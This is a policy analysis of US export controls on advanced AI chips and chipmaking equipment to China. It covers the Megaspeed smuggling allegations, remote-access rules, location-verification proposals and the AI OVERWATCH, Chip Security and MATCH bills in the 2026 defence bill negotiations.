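The Biden administration had tried to make diversion harder by controlling where chips could go. According to the American law firm Steptoe (2025), its AI Diffusion Rule put 19 countries in a low-risk tier that could buy chips largely without restriction. It effectively barred sales to 25 others, including China, and let all other countries buy up to a limit. The rule also introduced the first export controls on AI models' weights.

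BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, arguing that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Burnham partly agreed, writing in FDD's *Trump Administration Discards Proposed Framework for Preventing Diversion of AI Tech* (2025) that the rule was too rigid and would have held back AI industries in allied countries. But he thought it would probably have made "significant progress" in keeping leading technology from China, and that dropping it would let China exploit existing gaps.

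Burnham proposed letting customers abroad buy freely if they met US security conditions. They would have to screen foreign investment, align their export controls with Washington's, protect research and support US foreign policy interests. This would reward cooperation, which a fixed tier did not. It would also remove the rule's limit on quantity, which was its safeguard if a trusted buyer turned out to be a front. Burnham did not explain how BIS would check that each customer kept its promises.

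The Gulf states would be a hard test of such a policy. Burnham wrote in May that investments in Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates had given Chinese AI firms more access to restricted components and data centres. That October the Financial Times reported on intelligence US agencies had gathered in 2022. Burnham responded in an FDD brief that technology transfers between the UAE and China should slow American AI exports to the region, and that Washington might have inadvertently approved funding for Chinese missile technology. The intelligence was three years old by then, so it is better evidence of the UAE's past conduct than of its behaviour under new conditions.

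In his May brief, Burnham also misread the guidance that BIS issued when it dropped the rule, writing that BIS was recommending practices that included allowing Americans to help train Chinese AI models. According to Steptoe, BIS instead warned that such help might require a licence if the models could serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Reed Smith (2025), another law firm, reads the guidance the same way and calls the policy "prohibitive". The warning mostly did not cover training for ordinary commercial purposes. Burnham may have taken that as permission, but BIS did not recommend it.

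### Chinese subsidiaries abroad

On 31 May 2026 the Commerce Department issued guidance saying that sales of advanced AI chips to Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries needed a licence. It allowed companies that had bought chips without one to keep using them until further notice. The podcast ChinaTalk called the guidance an "emergency patch" for a loophole.

Burnham's account in FDD's *Commerce Department Admits Failure To Enforce AI Export Controls on China* (2026) is inconsistent about whether the earlier sales were legal. He wrote that the guidance suggested American firms had "illicitly sold" the chips. But he also wrote that the licence requirement came from the Diffusion Rule, and that Commerce had not said whether the requirement remained active after enforcement stopped. If the requirement had lapsed, the sales did not violate it.

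The licence requirement was older than the Diffusion Rule. McGuire dates it to the autumn of 2023, when Commerce blocked sales to companies headquartered in China wherever they operated. Steptoe wrote in May 2025 that abandoning the Diffusion Rule left earlier chip controls unaffected. If so, the subsidiaries needed licences all along, and Burnham correctly called unlicensed sales illicit but misidentified the source of the loophole.

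According to Morrison Foerster, however, a rule that BIS issued in November 2026 "restores prior license requirements" for three groups of countries, all of which include China. That wording suggests that the Diffusion Rule had replaced the earlier requirements, so a seller could argue that no license requirement clearly applied once BIS stopped enforcing the replacement. But the phrase refers to destinations and may not settle what the law required for a Chinese-owned company in Malaysia. BIS had at least left room for doubt for a year, and Burnham's brief does not establish that any particular seller broke the law.

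It also does not establish how many chips were involved. Burnham pointed to a surge in orders from Southeast Asia, where many Chinese subsidiaries are based, but he acknowledged that the region was also building data centres rapidly. He wanted Congress to investigate the scale of the sales and the Commerce Department to start cutting off Chinese firms' access to chips they had obtained unlawfully.

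### Megaspeed

The allegations against Megaspeed involve smuggling, hidden Chinese ownership and remote access. According to press reports that C4ADS and Epoch cite, the company imported $4.6 billion worth of Nvidia hardware, including at least 136,000 chips. Nvidia reportedly found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites, which leaves about 50,000 unaccounted for. Investigators also want to know whether Megaspeed was a front for a Chinese company. If it was, its suppliers may have needed licences even for chips that stayed in Southeast Asia.

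McGuire, drawing on the New York Times, describes several warning signs about Megaspeed. In November 2023, three weeks after Commerce extended the controls to Chinese-headquartered companies worldwide, Megaspeed's ownership passed to a new Singaporean entity. Four days later it became a certified Nvidia cloud provider, although it had no customers and no experience of running data centres. It ended 2023 with $5.7 million in cash. Alibaba then agreed to become its main customer, and Megaspeed raised billions of dollars to buy chips. Nvidia reportedly put it on an internal "do not sell" list in June 2025, but other Nvidia customers kept supplying it.

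Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. One of its directors, Tan Yong Pong, said the company took US export law "extremely seriously" and would cooperate with American investigators, according to Tatlow (2026) in *The Nvidia 'spy' was real, but China export controls are realer*.

FDD's analysts soon commented on the case. On 10 November 2026 Singleton called for Democrats and Republicans to cooperate to stop China from winning the AI race, and presented the affair as a lesson about export controls. Three days later Matt Pottinger and Liza Tobin wrote that it would be "a breathtaking breach of national security" if a former head of Megaspeed had channelled Nvidia chips to China while the administration looked away. Their judgement depended on both claims being true, and neither had been proved.

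Jensen Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December. According to McGuire, Huang said he had probably become aware around 2025 that some Nvidia chips might be reaching China through smugglers. He said he had not known at the time that Megaspeed was diverting chips, and that he could not answer for whom his customers sold to. He did not tell senators how many chips Megaspeed had received.

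Huang's testimony may conflict with his public statements. Burnham had quoted him as saying in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion". The date "around 2025" is too vague to establish whether Huang already knew of the smuggling when he said this. A Senate Banking Committee letter also cited the smuggling cases in questioning Nvidia's compliance. The New York Times reported on 1 December that Nvidia had repeatedly overlooked signs of diversion, according to Raw Story's *Scathing new report on Trump-backed tech CEO dubbed 'massive national security scandal'* (2026). McGuire sees at least a massive compliance failure, but leaves it to investigators to determine what Nvidia knew.

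### The remote-access rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could generally rent advanced chips abroad without anyone needing a licence, as long as it was not under sanctions and did not use them for a prohibited purpose. The controls mostly covered physical shipments, and the rented chips never entered China. Epoch's smuggling estimate excludes this computing power.

The new rule, which took effect on 19 November, requires a licence for advanced chips used in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China. It also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk of diversion. Morrison Foerster notes an exception for many buyers with American headquarters if the exporter reports the sales.

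The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations said he had never seen a BIS rule that BIS had not written.

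Under this rule, Megaspeed's suppliers would need a licence to ship to Singapore even if Megaspeed's owners really were Singaporean. A large rental contract with Alibaba would also need one. The rule is narrower than the Diffusion Rule, which required licences worldwide. It gives easier treatment to American-owned buyers, whereas Burnham proposed giving it to countries that tighten their own security. It does not close the gap that Burnham and McGuire identified, which is that suppliers can sell to Aivres inside the United States without a licence.

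## Chipmaking equipment and the bills before Congress

### Why FDD wants the controls in statute

The executive branch made nearly all the chip controls and can withdraw them without asking Congress. As Trump was planning a trip to Beijing in April 2026, Craig Singleton told an FDD Action briefing that controls lose their value once they become "transactional". He feared that Washington would trade a long-term advantage for a short-term diplomatic gain. FDD Action wants Congress to write the controls into law, so that companies know what to plan for and a president cannot waive the controls to get a deal.

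What Singleton feared has precedents. In 2025 BIS dropped its restriction on chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth exports, and it suspended the Affiliates Rule during trade talks. Export controls were in dispute again when Trump met Xi in September 2026, and Senate Democrats pressured Trump over his dealings with Xi, according to Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026).

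But the software case also shows a drawback of putting restrictions into law. The United States got its supply of magnets back by lifting a restriction that was only weeks old, and a statute might have prevented that. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, the other speaker at the briefing, said that American negotiators are stronger when Congress limits what they can concede. That holds for concessions the country should never make, but Congress has to know in advance which ones those are.

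Laws are also slow to change. Nvidia announced the H20 a month after BIS tightened its thresholds in October 2023, and Congress could hardly have responded that quickly. A law that left the thresholds to BIS would be easier to keep current, but it would also return some discretion to the executive branch.

### The June 2026 letter and the defence bill

On 17 June 2026, FDD Action and 21 other signatories asked the leaders of both parties in Congress to add five measures to the annual defence bill, the NDAA. Four concern chips and the machines that make them, and the fifth concerns the copying of AI models. FDD Action led the effort, according to its *National Security Experts Urge Congress to Include AI Export Control Provisions* (2026).

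Singleton and three FDD colleagues signed, but Jack Burnham and Matt Pottinger, who wrote much of FDD's criticism of the chip sales, did not. Chris McGuire, whose estimates of Chinese chip production FDD Action uses, also signed.

The defence bill is an attractive way to pass export controls because Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century. In July 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) reported a move to add three export control measures to it. The House passed its version of the bill that month by 216 votes to 212 (Williams, 2026, *House narrowly passes $1.15 trillion defense bill*), and the two chambers then had to agree on a common text.

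On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. His approval was the last the negotiators needed, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). Congressional leaders were expected to release the final text within days, so the terms described below could still change.

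### The AI OVERWATCH Act

The AI OVERWATCH Act would require the administration to submit exports of advanced AI chips to Congress before they go ahead, as it must with weapons sales to foreign governments. This would give Congress a formal chance to stop such exports, which it lacked when the president allowed sales of the H200.

The White House saw the bill as an intrusion, and David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, endorsed the complaint that it would undermine the president's authority. The House Foreign Affairs Committee nevertheless approved it in January 2026 with only two votes against. The complaint is weak on constitutional grounds, since the Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate foreign commerce and BIS gets its authority from a statute. It is stronger as a practical objection, because a president who needs Congress's consent for each large sale has less to offer in a negotiation,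 though FDD Action regards that limit as the purpose of the bill.

Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, got the AI OVERWATCH Act into the Senate's defence bill in July, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The negotiated version's main provisions bar sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips.

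The ban would change little at first, because the US government was not licensing Blackwell chips for China. It would mainly stop the president from offering them at a summit. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, an 18-month ban would expire in June 2028, about seven months before his term ends.

The H200 would fall under the 30-day review, which may be a weak check. To stop an arms sale, Congress normally has to pass a joint resolution, which the president can veto. Trump vetoed three such resolutions in 2019, on weapons for Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, and the Senate failed to override him. If the chip review works the same way, a determined president will usually get the sale through. He would have to defend it in public first, which might deter some sales, but the negotiated text would not prohibit a repeat of the H200 decision.

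### The Chip Security Act

Smugglers depend on nobody knowing where a chip is after it leaves the seller. The Chip Security Act would require exporters to verify the location of advanced chips and report signs of diversion. Nvidia no longer disputes that its chips are being smuggled. Jensen Huang told Scott at the December hearing, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

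One way to check a chip's location is to time its replies. A trusted server in a known place sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a valid reply after 2 milliseconds, the signal took at most 1 millisecond each way, so the chip is within about 200 kilometres. Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 26 milliseconds to reply over fibre. Network delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but its owner cannot make it seem nearer without extracting the key.

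A check like this would have been much harder to fool than the inspections in the Super Micro case, because a dummy server with a copied label has no key to sign with. But Hanoi is less than 200 kilometres from the Chinese border, so a check from there could show which side of the border a chip was on only if the delays were very short. A disconnected chip would not reply at all, and BIS would then have to find out whether its owner had smuggled it or just switched it off.

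Nvidia objected on security grounds, arguing in 2025 that governments should not require back doors (hidden ways into a system) or kill switches (which disable a chip remotely) because hackers could exploit both. The location check needs neither. The chip has to prove its identity and answer promptly, but nobody has to read the customer's data or be able to turn the chip off. The negotiated text is even less strict, since it would let the Commerce Department require either location tracking or inventory monitoring.

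Nvidia's worry has some basis, however. Attackers can probe any function that responds to outside messages. The bill as introduced in 2025 required the Commerce Department to study additional security mechanisms, and later rules based on that study might cover more than location. Foreign buyers may also distrust a chip that reports to the U.S. government.

On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States that rent out its chips would have to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for US government audits. Software that a customer installs is easier to remove than a function built into the chip, but Nvidia can no longer easily argue that tracking itself is unacceptable.

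### The Remote Access Security Act

A location check would not catch a Chinese company that rents chips in Singapore, because the chips are where they should be. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House passed in January 2026, addresses this gap. The signatories of the June letter wanted Congress to bar companies tied to China from using advanced American chips through the cloud, and to make US cloud providers verify who their customers are.

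BIS has since acted on part of this with its November 2026 rule on data centres abroad. That rule applies to the chips, while a law along the lines of the letter would apply to the rental service, so it could also cover data centres inside the United States, where no chip is exported. The signatories cited a 2024 Reuters report on Chinese organisations that used cloud services from Amazon and its competitors to reach restricted chips. A law would also be harder to withdraw than a BIS rule.

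Such a law would give cloud providers the added work of identifying the real customer behind each account. A Chinese developer turned away by an American provider might also rent Huawei's chips, which is a version of Huang's argument about losing the market to Huawei.

This bill is not one of the three that Scott approved in December. The negotiators instead added language backed by Senator Dave McCormick, on remote access to overseas data centres, to the AI OVERWATCH Act. Scott had complained at the hearing about Chinese developers using chips in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, according to Hendrix. Neither his complaint nor the new language clearly covers rentals inside the United States.

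### Printing advanced chips on older machines

While the other bills would keep American chips from China, the MATCH Act would make it harder for China to produce its own. It concerns lithography machines, which use light to print circuits on silicon.

The wavelength of the light a machine uses limits how fine the circuits can be. The narrowest lines it can print in one pass are roughly a quarter of the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how widely its lens gathers light. The best DUV machines use light of 193 nanometres and have an aperture of 1.35, so their narrowest lines are about 36 nanometres. EUV machines use light of 13.5 nanometres, and with an aperture of 0.33 they can in principle print lines of 10 nanometres.

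China cannot buy EUV machines, so its chipmakers use DUV machines several times on the same layer, a method called multi-patterning. They split a dense pattern into two or more sparser ones and print the lines of one between the lines of another. In theory, two passes lower the limit to about 18 nanometres, and more passes lower it further. China makes "7-nanometre" class chips this way, while FDD Action says the leading edge elsewhere is 4 nanometres. These names refer to generations of manufacturing and do not give the width of the lines.

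The extra passes take time and spoil chips. Each pass must line up with the last to within a few nanometres, and a fault in any one can ruin the chip. If thirty steps each spoiled 5 per cent of the chips, only about 21 per cent would survive. According to FDD Action, Huawei's yield, the share of chips that work, can fall to 20 per cent of TSMC's. At that rate, Huawei must process five silicon wafers to get as many good chips as TSMC gets from one. Even so, FDD Action expects that from 2027 China will be able to make the millions of chips it needs to compete with the United States.

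China therefore needs many machines in good working order. FDD Action says Huawei and other Chinese companies imported hundreds of older DUV machines from the Netherlands in 2023 and 2024. Each costs about $100 million and needs constant servicing by engineers from ASML, its Dutch manufacturer. The laser wears out, and the optics and moving parts drift. Multi-patterning also leaves less room for error than ordinary printing.

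### The MATCH Act and a servicing ban

The MATCH Act, introduced in April 2026, would give allies such as the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to match American restrictions on selling and servicing advanced chipmaking equipment in China. If they refused, the Commerce Department would have to apply US controls to their companies' equipment (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). The legal basis would be that the machines contain American components, an approach similar to the foreign direct product rule. Singleton said Beijing was exploiting "seams between Washington and allies", because a foreign supplier can take over a sale that an American company has to refuse.

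Fedasiuk made the boldest claim for the bill at the April briefing, saying that stopping the sale and servicing of these machines was "really our only way of hamstringing Huawei in the near future". In its summary of the call, FDD Action added that a servicing ban could make Huawei's DUV machines obsolete within a few years. Fedasiuk is not an FDD analyst, though FDD Action adopted his argument.

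The mechanism is plausible, but the timing is uncertain. The summary does not cover how fast the machines fail without ASML, how many spare parts Chinese companies hold, or how much of the work their own engineers can do. The companies could take parts from some machines to keep others running. Output would then fall gradually, and Huawei would probably reserve the working machines for its most important chips.

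Fedasiuk also said Congress had little direct leverage over high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. The letter that FDD Action led two months later said DUV machines let the Chinese companies CXMT and YMTC make memory chips. If so, a servicing ban would also affect memory, and Fedasiuk understated what the bill could do.

### The allies' objections

The Dutch government objects most to American law reaching Dutch companies. A foreign ministry spokesperson called such measures "unacceptable between partners", and Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, the trade minister, told parliament that the bill might leave ASML unable to do business in China at all (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). In early December, the Dutch parliament wrote to Congress, warning that the bill could undermine the technological advantage it was supposed to protect (The Hague Insider,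 *Dutch parliament sends letter urging US Congress to rethink MATCH Act*, 2026). Rob Jetten, the prime minister, then announced a direct appeal to Congress (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten takes fight over MATCH Act and ASML*, 2026).

The Dutch equipment maker ASML got nearly a third of its revenue from China in 2025 and expects about 20 per cent in 2026. IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) puts the sales at risk at up to $9 billion. Roger Dassen, ASML's finance chief, argued that restrictions would only push Chinese competitors to build their own machines faster.

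Dassen has the same kind of interest as Huang and makes a similar argument, which is probably weaker for lithography than for chips. Nikon and Canon of Japan have made lithography machines for decades and still lost most of the advanced market to ASML, so Chinese newcomers are likely to need a long time to catch up. But a servicing ban would give every Chinese chipmaker a reason to buy a worse domestic machine, since it could no longer count on ASML to maintain a better one.

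Cold War history strengthens the allies' objection. In June 1982 the Reagan administration extended its sanctions on a Soviet gas pipeline to European companies that used American technology. Britain, France and other allies told their companies to honour their contracts, and Washington lifted the sanctions that November. CoCom, which relied on its members' agreement, lasted for decades, although its controls leaked. The United States has more leverage over ASML than it had over the pipeline suppliers, because ASML cannot easily replace its American components. Using that leverage could still make the Dutch less willing to help with the next control, and BIS needs foreign governments' help to catch diversion.

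In the December negotiations, Congress kept the 150-day deadline but softened the servicing terms. The original bill would have banned companies such as ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, while the new version would let them do so with US permission. Whether Fedasiuk's prediction comes true now depends on how often the Commerce Department refuses permission. A president could also promise Beijing more servicing permits at a summit, the kind of bargaining Singleton wanted Congress to prevent.

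### Enforcement and model copying

FDD Action also supports several smaller enforcement bills. The BIS STRENGTH Act would give the agency more resources, and the Stop Stealing Our Chips Act would reward insiders who report violations. Two others would raise penalties, which FDD Action says companies often treat as a cost of doing business, and give prosecutors more time to bring cases. Rewards look the most promising of these for a scheme like the one alleged at Super Micro, which several insiders would have known about. The Deterring American AI Model Theft Act would allow sanctions on those who copy American models through distillation, in which a developer sends a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. Singleton considers distillation a way around the chip controls because the copier needs less computing than the original developer did. The bill could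 be difficult to enforce, since a copier can spread its questions over many accounts that look like ordinary customers. None of these bills is among the three that Scott approved.

### The chances of passage

In 2025 Nvidia, with White House support, successfully lobbied to remove an earlier chip bill by Banks from the defence package. Banks told Huang in December 2026 that the company had spent $5 million on the effort. The scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive made it harder for Nvidia to repeat that success. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said in November that a consensus was growing for limits on chip exports, according to The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, supports all three bills.

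Some opposition remained on the right. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, Tiahrt (2026) urged Congress to leave out provisions that could harm the American chip industry. Trump could also veto the whole package, but Darrell West of the Brookings Institution thinks he will have to sign because he wants the military spending, according to Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026). Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, who signed the June letter and wants the measures to pass, put the chance that at least a couple of them would pass at up to 65 per cent. He gave that estimate before Scott's approval became widely known.
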